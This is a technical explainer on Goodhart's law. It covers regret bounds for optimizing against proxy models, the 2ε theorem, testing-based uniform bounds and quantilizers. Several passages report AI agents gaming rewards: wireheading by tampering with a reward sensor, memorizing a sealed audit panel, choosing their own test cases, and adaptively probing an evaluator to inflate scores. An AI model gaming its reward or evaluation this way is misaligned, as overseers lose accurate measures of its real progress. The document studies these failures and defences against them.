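# Uniform and average-case model error: what an optimizer loses by trusting a model

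## Optimizing a model instead of the real objective

An optimizer is any procedure that searches a set of options for the one with the highest score. It can be an engineer comparing five drawings or a program trying a million. In many problems, the real score is impossible to compute, or too slow or expensive to measure for every option. The optimizer then scores options with a stand-in, such as a simulator, a statistical model of past data or a learned estimate of what people would approve. The stand-in differs from the real score on some options, and what the optimizer loses depends on which options those are. This problem arises in engineering design, economics, statistics and machine learning, often under different names.

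Suppose a firm wants to build the footbridge that carries the heaviest load before it fails. It simulates the designs on a computer instead of building and testing each one, then builds the design with the highest simulated failure load. The *objective*, f(x), is the true failure load of a design x, which the firm cannot see directly. The *model*, g(x), is the simulated failure load. The *error* is e(x) = g(x) − f(x), so a positive error means that the simulated failure load is too high.

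*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the objective a goal and the model a metric, each a function that assigns a number to every possible state of a system. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the gap between goal and metric the discrepancy, which corresponds to the error here. In machine learning the objective is usually called the "true reward" and the model a "reward model" or "proxy". Typically, as at OpenAI, the objective is for a system to produce helpful answers. Only a careful human reader can judge helpfulness, so OpenAI trains a separate model to predict human preferences and optimizes the predictions. OpenAI acknowledges that human preferences may also fail to measure what it cares about, so the objective in one problem can itself be a proxy for something else.

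### Regret and disappointment

The firm's choice of design can go wrong in two ways. *Regret* is the true value of the best option, b, minus the true value of the chosen option, c, or f(b) − f(c). *Disappointment* is the model value of the chosen option minus its true value, g(c) − f(c), which is the model's error at c. Three designs and three imaginary simulators show how regret and disappointment can differ. All loads are in tonnes.

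| | Arch | Truss | Beam | Design chosen | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure load | 100 | 90 | 70 | | | |
| Simulator A | 120 | 110 | 90 | Arch | 0 | 20 |
| Simulator B | 85 | 90 | 65 | Truss | 10 | 0 |
| Simulator C | 98 | 91 | 105 | Beam | 30 | 35 |

Simulator A overestimates the strength of every design by 20 tonnes. It still ranks them correctly, so the firm builds the arch, which is the best choice even though it carries 20 tonnes less than expected. With simulator B, the firm builds the truss, which is exactly as strong as expected, but the arch would have carried 10 tonnes more. Simulator C is nearly right about the arch and the truss but badly overestimates the beam, so the firm builds the beam, the weakest of the three designs.

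Disappointment is also easier to observe than regret. The firm can measure its disappointment by testing the bridge it built, but to measure its regret it would need the true strength of the best design, which it does not know. A project that meets its forecast may therefore have a large regret that nobody notices.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines regret for language models in nearly the same way. Its optimizer picks answers partly at random, so regret is the expected true reward under a comparator policy (a rule for answering that earns a high true reward) minus the expected true reward of the optimizer's answers.

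### Two ways to state how accurate a model is

An engineer who calls a simulator "accurate to within 5 tonnes" may mean that 5 tonnes is a *uniform error bound*, a number ε such that |e(x)| ≤ ε for every option x the optimizer can choose. The smallest such bounds for the three simulators are 20, 15 and 35 tonnes. The bound depends on the list of options as well as on the simulator. If the firm rules out beams before it starts, the bound for simulator C drops from 35 tonnes to 2.

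*Average-case error* is the mean of |e(x)|, or of e(x)², over options drawn from a *reference distribution*, which is the distribution of options used to fit or test the model. Suppose the firm's engineers check the simulators against records of 100 earlier load tests, on 49 arches, 49 trusses and 2 beams. Simulator C has a mean absolute error of about 2.2 tonnes, against 7.5 for simulator B and 20 for simulator A. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, but the order stays the same, with mean squared errors of about 27, 111 and 400. Simulator C looks best by either average, yet it leads the firm to the weakest bridge. Beams are so rare in the records that its 35-tonne error on them doesn't raise either average enough to change the ranking.

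Huang and colleagues use average-case error. They measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error on answers drawn from the base policy, which is the language model before any selection among its answers. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares both kinds of error. Earlier work on robust decision-making had assumed that the proxy reward differs from the true one by at most a constant in every state and for every action. Laidlaw and colleagues reject that assumption as unrealistic, because in many realistic cases the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They require only that the two correlate over the situations that a base policy visits.

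One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, so average speed is a sensible choice of proxy. But in this simulator and three other realistic settings, optimizing the proxy without restraint broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than under the base policy. Requiring correlation is in one respect even weaker than requiring a small mean error, because correlation ignores constant offsets. Simulator A, for example, is 20 tonnes too high throughout but correlates perfectly with the truth.

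### Why a good test score is an average

Nearly every accuracy figure that people quote for a learned model describes average-case error. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the training loss, which is the mean penalty for error over the training examples. Engineers then compute the same sort of mean on a test set of examples kept out of training. If the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, the result estimates the mean error over the reference distribution. Neither number bounds the largest error over all options.

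A bigger test set closes the gap only slowly. If an option turns up once in a million draws from the reference distribution, a test set of 1,000 examples has about one chance in a thousand of containing it, so even an enormous error on that option would almost certainly leave the test score unchanged. Without further knowledge, for instance that the true values change smoothly from one option to the next, the test gives no information about that option. But an optimizer that scores every option will score this one too, and may well choose it if the error is large and positive.

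Search therefore changes which options matter. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, describe the process for protein design, where the aim is to find an amino-acid sequence with some property that no known protein has. One simple algorithm starts with a known protein and uses the model to score every single-mutation variant. It keeps the variant with the best prediction and repeats the step from there until the computing budget runs out. Each round can carry the candidate further from the proteins in the training data. Designers want this because a protein with unprecedented properties cannot be among the old examples, but a learned model is least trustworthy far from its training data. *Beyond the training set* (2023) makes the same point about design in materials science and chemistry, where deep-learning models may make arbitrarily large errors far from their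 training data.

If the designers knew where the search would end, they could fit the model to be accurate there, but the search cannot start without the model. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this circular dependence feedback covariate shift. Refitting the model after each round of search helps, but Fannjiang and Listgarten point out that, to imitate the new designs, refitting has to rely on the few old examples that resemble them, so the model in effect learns from less data.

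A simulator built on physical laws is less exposed to this problem. Fannjiang and Listgarten expect biophysical models that rely on little data to have roughly the same accuracy everywhere, even if learned models beat them close to the training examples. "Roughly" matters here, though, because a physics simulator can also be much worse on some designs than on others. Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator*, work out a case in which the error has an exact formula. Their optimizer distributes a limited amount of heat-conducting material over a square plate so as to keep the average temperature low. The score is a cost, so lower is better. To compute it they use the finite element method, which cuts the plate into small cells and solves the heat equation approximately on them. For every design,

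true cost = simulated cost + ‖u − u_h‖²,

where u is the true temperature field, u_h is the computed one, and the double bars stand for a measure of the distance between them. The last term is a square, so the simulated cost is never too high. With value taken as the negative of cost, the error e is never negative, and every design looks at least as good as it really is.

A design can thus have a low simulated cost either because it conducts heat well or because the solver is inaccurate on it. Pimanov and Oseledets call designs of the second kind "false minima". The familiar example is a checkerboard, in which solid cells alternate with near-empty ones and touch each other only at their corners. Refining the computational grid reduces the error slowly, because the solution converges worst at those corners. Pimanov and Oseledets added a penalty to the simulated cost, proportional to an estimate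 of the solver's error on each design. The checkerboards disappeared even when the penalty had a small weight.

### Optimization pressure

The harder an optimizer selects, the less its choices resemble the options used to check the model. *Optimization pressure* is how far selection moves the chosen options away from the reference distribution. Manheim and Garrabrant represent it by a threshold c. The decision-maker admits only states whose metric is at least c, so raising c raises the pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the fraction α of options that the optimizer keeps when it selects those with the highest proxy scores, so the pressure grows as α shrinks toward zero.

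OpenAI uses a more general measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much one probability distribution departs from another. In the simplest case, it depends only on the fraction just described. If the optimizer draws options from the reference distribution until one falls in the top fraction α, the divergence is −ln α nats. Keeping the top hundredth is 4.6 nats of optimization, and keeping the top millionth is 13.8. KL divergence also applies to methods that don't draw and discard options, such as reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error toward higher reward.

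Whether optimization pressure does harm depends on whether the model's error is unusually large and positive on the options the pressure leads to. A firm could search a billion designs with a simulator that overestimates every one by 20 tonnes and still find the strongest bridge.

### Goodhart's law and the two claims

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had begun to target whichever measure of the money supply had shown the steadiest relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the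 banks had targeted. Goodhart later called the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant have since divided the failures named after Goodhart into four kinds.

Neither wording quantifies the loss. When a measure stops tracking its goal, the optimizer might lose almost nothing or nearly everything there was to gain. *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, an online post about reward functions, shows that if the model is wrong by at most ε on every option, the option it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the true best. A reader objects in a comment that uniform bounds are unrealistic in many cases and that a low average error is a more plausible assumption. But a low average error gives no comparable guarantee, because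 a strong search can settle on the options where the model is most wrong.

Both claims have short proofs, and seven cases illustrate them. Three allow exact calculation: reward functions with bounded error, models accurate only on average, and choices among noisy estimates. The other four are language models that select answers by a learned reward, an agent that trains inside its own model of a game, designs optimized against old data, and antennas and walking robots that evolved in physics simulators.

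## A reward function wrong by at most ε everywhere

Eric Langlois proved the 2ε bound for reward functions in *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a July 2018 post on the AI Alignment Forum.

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the average reward per step that an agent collects by following it for a long time. The options x are policies, f(x) is the value of x under the true reward function, and g(x) is its value under the approximate one.

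Suppose the approximate reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action. The error e(x) of a policy is the average of the reward errors at the states and actions it visits, so it also lies between −ε and ε. A uniform bound on reward error is therefore also a uniform bound on policy error. This saves a lot of checking, because with 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards but about 10⁶⁰ policies that assign one action to each state.

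### The proof

As before, b is the best policy and c the chosen one, which has the highest model value. Adding and subtracting g(b) and g(c) splits the regret into three differences:

f(b) − f(c) = [f(b) − g(b)] + [g(b) − g(c)] + [g(c) − f(c)]

The first difference is the amount by which the model underrates the best policy, which is at most ε. The second is at most zero, because no policy has a higher model value than c. The third is the disappointment, which is also at most ε. The regret is therefore at most 2ε.

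The argument doesn't depend on rewards or policies, and it is used in other fields. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses it to explain why learning from examples works. There, the learner chooses among prediction rules. The objective is a rule's expected loss on new cases, and the model is its average loss on the training examples. If the two differ by at most ε/2 for every rule under consideration, the rule with the lowest training loss has an expected loss within ε of the lowest among those rules.

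The bound of 2ε can't be replaced by a smaller multiple of ε. In the footbridge example, the arch truly carries 100 tonnes and the truss 90, so a simulator accurate to within 5 tonnes could rate both at 95. If the firm then breaks the tie in favour of the truss, it loses 10 tonnes, exactly 2ε. The loss can be nearly as large without a tie. If the truss truly carried 90.2 tonnes, the simulator could rate it at 95.2 and rank it first, for a loss of 9.8. But when the best design beats every other by more than 2ε, a simulator with this accuracy always ranks it first.

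### Sharper versions

The first and third differences in the proof are −e(b) and e(c), so the argument gives a more precise result before ε comes in at all:

regret ≤ e(c) − e(b)

A constant bias cancels out of this expression. The three simulators in the footbridge example show how loose the cruder bound can be (all figures are in tonnes).

| | 2ε | e(c) − e(b) | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
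| Simulator A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator B | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Simulator C | 70 | 37 | 30 |

For simulator A, the cruder bound comes entirely from constant bias. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that constant bias is equally harmless for language models. If a proxy reward equals the true reward plus a constant, picking the highest-scoring of n answers cannot systematically lower the true reward as n grows, however large the constant. The remaining difference between the last two columns is the margin by which the simulator scores the chosen design above the truly best design, which is 5 tonnes for simulator B and 7 for simulator C.

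The firm cannot compute e(b) because it doesn't know which design is best, but it can still tighten the bound by correcting for any bias it knows about. Simulator B has errors of −15, 0 and −5 tonnes. Adding 7.5 tonnes to all its results doesn't change the ranking of the designs, but it reduces the largest error from 15 to 7.5 tonnes, so the bound on regret, 2ε, falls from 30 to 15. In general, the regret is at most the difference between the highest and lowest errors.

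The proof also assumed that the optimizer finds the option with the highest model value. If it instead finds an option whose model value is δ lower, the second difference can be as large as δ, and the regret is at most 2ε + δ. Langlois's general statement allows this difference to be as large as ε, which gives a bound of 3ε.

For hard search problems, computer scientists often guarantee a fraction α of the optimum instead of a fixed distance from it. Hu (2026), in *JointServe*, needs this form for a system that runs several language models on one graphics processor too small to hold them all. The system has to decide which pieces of the models, and which records of ongoing sessions, stay in fast memory. It estimates how likely each item is to be needed again and how long restoring it would take, and looks for the set of items that saves the most work. Finding the very best set is expensive,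 so Hu's algorithm accepts a set c with at least α times the highest estimated benefit. If the estimate for every possible set is within ε of the truth, then

f(c) ≥ g(c) − ε ≥ α·g(b) − ε ≥ α·[f(b) − ε] − ε = α·f(b) − (1 + α)ε

With α = 0.9, the system loses at most a tenth of the best possible benefit to imperfect search, plus at most 1.9ε to errors in its estimates.

Here ε is harder to keep small than in Langlois's problem. A policy's value is an average of rewards, so small errors in the rewards stay small, but a set's benefit is a sum over its items, so their errors can add up. If each of 200 items is off by a millisecond, the total can be off by 200 milliseconds. Relative errors don't accumulate this way. Hu shows that if every estimate is within a fraction ζ of the truth, the chosen set has at least α(1 − ζ)/(1 + ζ) of the best possible benefit. With estimates good to 10% and a perfect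 search (α = 1), that is about 82%, regardless of the number of items.

### Which errors do harm

Since regret is at most e(c) − e(b), the only errors that matter are overrating the chosen policy c by much and underrating the best policy b by much. In a Markov decision process, the approximate reward must therefore not be much too high where the chosen policy goes or much too low where the best policy goes, but it can be far too low everywhere else. Langlois concludes that, without better information, it is safer for a reward estimate to err on the low side.

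Langlois illustrates this with a state space that is the number line. The true reward is 1 at the point 1 and 0 everywhere else. An approximate reward has the same shape but peaks at 0.999. Although the peak has moved by only 0.001, the approximate reward is too high by 1 at 0.999 and too low by 1 at 1. The optimizer therefore goes to 0.999 and gets a true reward of 0. Here ε = 1, which is the whole range of rewards, so the 2ε bound is uninformative.

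A second approximate reward has a much larger maximum error, 10, but the optimizer loses nothing by trusting it. It gives 0.999 at the point 1, 0.001 at the point 0.999, and −10 at the point 2, where the true reward is 0. The optimizer still goes to the point 1, because the large error is an underestimate at a point the best policy never visits. "Small error" in the theorem therefore refers to the values the reward function assigns, so a small mistake about which states deserve the reward can be a very large error.

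The condition on the chosen policy is easier to check than the condition on the best policy. The firm, or whoever runs the optimizer, can observe what the chosen policy does and measure its true reward there, though the search tends to find any overestimates. Underestimates at the best policy are hard to rule out because nobody knows where that policy goes.

Langlois gets around this second difficulty by changing the comparison. The proof never used the fact that b is the best policy, only that its model value is no higher than that of c. For any comparison policy h,

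f(h) − f(c) ≤ e(c) − e(h)

So h can be the behaviour of a person, whose states and actions are available for inspection. Langlois sketches a procedure along these lines:

1. Fit an approximate reward to human demonstrations with known rewards, making sure that it does not underrate them.
2. Find the policy that maximizes the approximate reward.
3. Record what that policy does, and collect some more human demonstrations.
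4. Lower the approximate reward on the policy's behaviour without underrating the human behaviour, then return to step 2.

If the procedure ends with a reward that neither underrates the human nor overrates the policy, the policy is at least as good as the human and possibly much better. Langlois calls the proposal "very flawed" and offers it only to show how the bound might be used. With this change, the guarantee is now relative to the human, so a policy could satisfy it and still be far from the best.

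More recent work on language models supports the claim that underestimates are often harmless. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient, the usual method of training a language model on rewards, which gradually makes high-reward answers more probable. They found that an answer whose proxy reward is below the average at the start of training will generally not gain probability, so an error that lowers that reward further does little harm unless the answer is the best one.

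Some underestimates even help. Shang and colleagues proved that an answer with a mediocre reward can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the model is initially more likely to give it than to give the best answer. Underrating the mediocre answer steers training away from it. The 2ε theorem cannot show this benefit because it assumes a perfect search. In the version with an imperfect search, 2ε + δ, such an error raises ε but can reduce δ by more. The proofs by Shang and colleagues cover simplified models with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, they scored reward models accounting for how harmful each mistake was. These scores usually predicted the results of training better than plain ranking accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

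### Average reward and total reward

Langlois's 2ε applies to the average reward per step. Much of reinforcement learning uses a discounted sum instead, in which a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times its face value, for some γ below 1. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so an error of ε at every step adds up to ε/(1 − γ) for a policy. The same three differences then give

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

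With γ = 0.99, this is 200ε. Lobel and Parr (2024) derive both steps in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* as part of a more general result. That result also allows for errors in the transition probabilities, while Langlois assumes the probabilities are known.

One reader called this bound "horrible" in a discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a later post on a related paper. The bound looks large partly because of its units. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum can be as high as 100, so a loss of 200ε is the same fraction of that range as 2ε is of the range for a single step. But the bound is weak when rewards are rare. In a game that gives 1 point, only at the end, a reward model that is off by 0.005 at each step can put the estimate of each policy's total reward off by 0.5 points. The bound on regret is then 1 point, which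 is the most any policy can earn.

### How testing can supply a uniform bound

Readers of Langlois's post doubted that uniform bounds are realistic. For a finite list of options, however, enough testing can provide one. Suppose there are K candidate programs for a task, and each either succeeds or fails on a randomly drawn case. The objective f(x) is the true success rate of program x, and the model g(x) is its success rate in n independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the chance that the two are far apart:

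P(|g(x) − f(x)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

This covers one program, but the optimizer will choose among all K, and it needs every estimate to be good at once. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the chance that any of the K estimates is off by more than ε is at most 2K·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk of failure p and solving for ε gives

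ε = √( ln(2K/p) / (2n) )

For K = 1,000 programs, n = 10,000 trials each and 95% confidence (p = 0.05), ε is about 0.023. With that confidence, the program with the best test result has a true success rate within about 0.046 of the highest on the list. For a million programs, ε rises only to about 0.030, because it depends on K only through its logarithm. Halving ε takes four times as many trials per program.

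The same calculation applies to Langlois's problem. Measuring each of the 400 rewards in the earlier example 10,000 times, with noise that keeps each measurement between 0 and 1, gives an ε of about 0.022. The regret per step is then at most about 0.044, even though the optimizer chooses among about 10⁶⁰ policies.

Testing a million programs separately, with 10,000 trials each, takes 10 billion trials. Sometimes all the candidates can be tested on the same cases. The union bound doesn't require the K estimates to be independent, so 10,000 labelled photographs are enough to score a million image classifiers. Where each candidate needs its own trials, dropping the weak ones early can reduce the total. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that on the order of (K/ε²)·ln(1/p) trials are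 enough to find an option within ε of the best. Testing all the options equally, with the union bound, takes on the order of (K/ε²)·ln(K/p). Fewer trials suffice because a rough estimate is enough to reject a poor option. The total still grows in proportion to K, and no method can avoid that.

For an option that nobody has tested, n = 0 and the formula gives an infinite ε. A learned model assigns values to untested options by generalizing from the tested ones, but Hoeffding's inequality does not bound the error of these values. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a "no free lunch" theorem that shows why no method of generalizing can provide such a bound by itself. If an algorithm learns to sort cases into two classes after seeing fewer than half of the possible cases, there is some true classification on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting an eighth or more of the cases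 wrong. Another algorithm would learn that same classification perfectly. The theorem holds because the unseen cases could have any labels, and averaged over all the possibilities, any guess about an unseen case is wrong half the time.

Knowing how smoothly the objective changes would help bound the error on untested options. Suppose the objective changes by at most L for each unit of distance between options. If every option lies within a distance r of a tested one, the tester can give each option the score of its tested neighbour, with an error of at most ε + Lr. But the number of tested options needed for this grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the options vary. And Langlois's reward with a single peak on the number line has no such L, so a grid of tests could miss the peak however fine the grid was.

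### A sealed test as a source of reward

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, apply a bound of this kind to a program rewarded for learning. They start from an old proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that a curious agent should receive a reward whenever its model of the world gets better at predicting, so that it looks for things it can learn. But the agent might find ways to collect the reward without learning anything useful.

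Mittal and Gupta measure progress on a fixed set of test cases, the audit panel, which the agent cannot choose, alter or train on. The reward after each step is the decrease in the agent's average loss on the panel, and is negative if the loss increases. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward is the initial loss minus the final loss. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all the states the agent's model can reach, between its loss on the panel and its expected loss on the full distribution of cases. The panel can make the initial model look at most Δ worse than it is and the final one at most Δ better, so the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long the run is. Mittal and Gupta checked this part of the argument in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

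Δ is a uniform error bound in which the options are states of the agent's model. If the N possible states are fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give the same formula as before, multiplied by the largest possible loss. In experiments on generated puzzles about transforming coloured grids, the measured deviation shrank roughly as n^−0.53, where n is the size of the panel, compared with n^−0.5 in the formula.

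The condition "fixed in advance" is essential. In one experiment, an attacker submitted 8,000 candidate updates to a panel of 200 cases and saw only the score of each. If all 8,000 had been fixed before the first score came back, the formula would give 2Δ = 1.64 at 95% confidence. But the attacker used each score to decide what to submit next, and the panel's scores overstated the attacker's progress by 3.24 on average, exceeding 1.64 in all 20 runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because different scores would have led the attacker to submit different updates. The updates it might have reached therefore far outnumber the 8,000 it submitted, and the true Δ for that larger collection is higher.

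Giving the attacker less information restored the limit. Scoring each submission on a fresh random part of the panel reduced the overstatement to 1.37. Three other changes each reduced it to zero: rounding the scores, releasing only one score, and using the Ladder, a method that reports a new score only when it clearly improves on the best so far. A bigger panel also helped, as the attacker won every run against panels of up to 800 cases and none against panels of 3,200 or more.

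The guarantee is worthless if the agent can train on the panel. With a panel of 24 cases, the agent memorized the answers and appeared to improve by 2.39, while its loss on fresh cases got worse by 1.50. The agent also must not choose its own test cases. When Mittal and Gupta scored it on examples it had selected, its apparent progress was about 40 times its progress on the sealed panel. They also found that the reward must penalize setbacks. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward indefinitely by forgetting and relearning the same thing, and in their test it accumulated a reward of about 1.4 with no real improvement.

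Even with all these precautions, the bound applies only to the agent's expected loss on the distribution the panel came from. Mittal and Gupta point out that this distribution may not capture everything the agent's deployer cares about.

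## A model accurate only on average, and the quantilizer

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to uniform bounds in a comment under *Bounding Goodhart's Law*. Demski's example of a very large error was wireheading, in which an agent fools the proxy entirely, for instance by tampering with the sensor that reports its reward. Demski thought that if the model is accurate only on average, say over the plans that people might think up, "quantilizers", which choose at random among high-scoring options, would do better than optimizers that maximize the proxy.

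### One bad design in a million

Suppose the firm has a million bridge designs, with true values evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Its model is exact for every design except the worst, which has a value of 0 but gets a score of 1.1. If every design counts equally, the mean absolute error is 1.1 divided by a million, or 0.0000011. Few real models come close to this accuracy. A test on 10,000 randomly drawn designs has a 99% chance of finding no error.

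If the firm scores all the designs and builds the highest-scoring one, it builds the worthless one. Its regret is 1, the most it could lose. The 2ε theorem still holds, but ε is 1.1, so the theorem only limits the regret to 2.2. A lower average error wouldn't necessarily help. With a billion designs and one such mistake, the mean absolute error would be a thousand times smaller and the regret would still be 1.

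A weaker search does much better. Suppose the firm draws n designs at random, allowing repeats, and builds the one with the highest score. If the bad design is among them, the firm builds it. Otherwise it builds the best design it drew, whose true value is on average about 1/(n + 1) below 1.

| Designs drawn | Chance of drawing the bad design | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.091 |
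| 100 | 0.01% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.632 |

More search lowers the expected regret at first and then raises it. For n draws, with n up to about 100,000, the expected regret is roughly 1/n + n/1,000,000, which is lowest at n = 1,000.

### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the search on purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. A quantilizer works as follows:

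1. Choose a reference distribution p over the options, such as how likely a person would be to pick each one.
2. Rank the options by model value.
3. Starting from the top, keep options until their combined probability under p reaches a chosen fraction q.
4. Draw one of the kept options at random, in proportion to its probability under p.

With q = 1, the quantilizer draws from the reference distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches full maximization. The firm can get the same guarantee without ranking every design by drawing 10,000 designs from p and building one of the top 100 at random.

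The guarantee follows from step 4. A kept option has a probability of p(x)/q, or slightly less if it is the last one kept and only part of its probability fits. Every other option has probability zero. So if π(x) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing x, then π(x) is never more than p(x)/q, and

expected |e| = Σ π(x)·|e(x)| ≤ Σ [p(x)/q]·|e(x)| = (mean absolute error)/q

With q = 1%, the firm keeps 10,000 designs: the bad one and the 9,999 best. It builds the bad one with probability 1 in 10,000, so the expected error is 0.00011. This is exactly 100 times the mean absolute error, as the formula allows. The expected regret is about 0.0051, compared with 1 for the full search.

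The three-part proof of the 2ε bound also carries over. The comparison is now with a quantilizer that ranks the options by their true values and uses the same p and q. Its expected error is also at most the mean absolute error divided by q, and its expected model value can't be higher than that of the real quantilizer. So the real quantilizer's expected true value is at most

2 × (mean absolute error)/q

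below that of the ideal one. In the example, this is 0.00022.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no method gives a better guarantee than quantilization when the model can overrate options but not underrate them. In the worst case for any optimizer, all of the model's error is on the option whose probability the optimizer has raised by the largest factor, so the only protection is to cap that factor. Under a cap of 1/q, an optimizer gets the highest expected model value by raising the top-ranked options to the cap and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

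This also explains why the quantilizer draws at random. If the firm always built the design ranked 10,000th, it would avoid the suspicious top score here, but it would fail completely if the model's one large error were on that design. Carey makes a similar point about optimizers that maximize a weighted sum of model value and resemblance to human behaviour. They can still settle on a single option that people rarely choose, so their losses have no limit.

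### How small to make q

Most of the 0.0051 regret comes from the random draw. Even if the model were perfect, a random design from the top 1% would be worth 0.995 on average, while full maximization would find the best design. A smaller q reduces this loss but makes the draw more likely to pick the bad design. At q = 0.1%, the expected regret in the example is 0.0015, and at q = 0.01% it rises to 0.010.

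Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how to balance the two losses. Their agent can reach any state and stay there. The reward it observes is correct except in a fraction s of the states, where it may have nothing to do with the true reward. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent visits every state, then settles in a random one of those with an observed reward of at least δ. The proof assumes that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass this threshold. The chance of settling in a corrupt state is therefore at most s/(1 − δ), and the expected true reward is at least

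δ·[1 − s/(1 − δ)]

This is highest at δ = 1 − √s, where the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √s)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this bound is about 0.06. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reward-maximizing agent can have a regret close to 1. If one design in a million is bad, the threshold is 0.999 and the regret is at most 0.002.

The firm needs to know s to set the threshold, but it can get a usable upper bound from random tests. If it tests 10,000 designs at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that s is below 0.03%, which limits the regret to about 0.034. These tests would give no useful value of ε, because they leave 99% of the designs unexamined.

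### Choosing the reference distribution

MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer depends strongly on the reference distribution. Suppose the firm used its own past choices as the reference distribution, instead of weighting all designs equally, and 1% of those choices were the worthless design. The mean absolute error would be at least 0.011, and a quantilizer with q = 1% would choose the worthless design every time.

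Wahi calculates a case like this for a toy language model whose outputs have an average true reward of 0.31 before optimization. With a proxy whose largest error is on an already common output, even an optimizer that could shift the probabilities only a limited distance raised the average proxy reward to 0.87 while lowering the true reward to 0.04. With a second proxy, which overrates rare outputs instead, the limited optimizer raised the true reward to 0.60. An unrestricted optimizer using the second proxy first raised the true reward to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as it optimized harder. Limiting the optimizer therefore protects against errors on rare options but not on common ones.

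Randomness over the wrong set of options doesn't help either. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Soft-max and ε-greedy, two common ways to randomize an agent's actions, send it to the corrupt state almost every time because most actions lead there. A quantilizer that chooses randomly among states instead of actions goes to each state half the time. It gets only half the reward, but a random choice can't do better with just two states, one of them corrupt.

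A good reference distribution can also rule out some unwanted strategies without anyone listing them. Critics had objected that an agent that settles for a good-enough result might build a maximizer to get it, since that would be effective. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the reference distribution. If people would build one once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most once in 10 million.

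### Repeated use

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose each of the million designs combines one of 1,000 decks with one of 1,000 sets of cables, and the firm chooses the deck and cables separately. With q = 1% for each choice, it keeps 10 decks and 10 sets of cables, which make 100 combinations. If the bad design's deck and cables are both among those kept, the firm builds that design with a probability of 1%, which is 100 times the risk of quantilizing over whole designs.

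In general, quantilizing m choices separately can multiply the probability of a particular combination by (1/q)^m. This does no special harm if the total error is just the sum of the errors of the parts, since each part has its own bound. But when the danger comes from the combination, the firm has to quantilize over complete plans or select much less at each step. To keep the overall factor at 100 over ten choices, q would have to be about 63% for each, which is hardly any selection.

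### Good options that are rare

The cap on probability also applies to good options. If an excellent design turns up once in a million draws from the reference distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. To find it reliably, the quantilizer would need a q of about one in a million, and the error bound would then be a million times the mean absolute error. If the reference distribution gives the design no probability, the quantilizer can't find it at any value of q. This is a serious drawback for protein designers, who want sequences unlike any in their data.

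Carey points out in an online note that language models can have the same problem. A model that imitates human text and continues a prompt acts like a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written that prompt. For an unusual prompt, q is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak.

### Overestimates, underestimates and three tests

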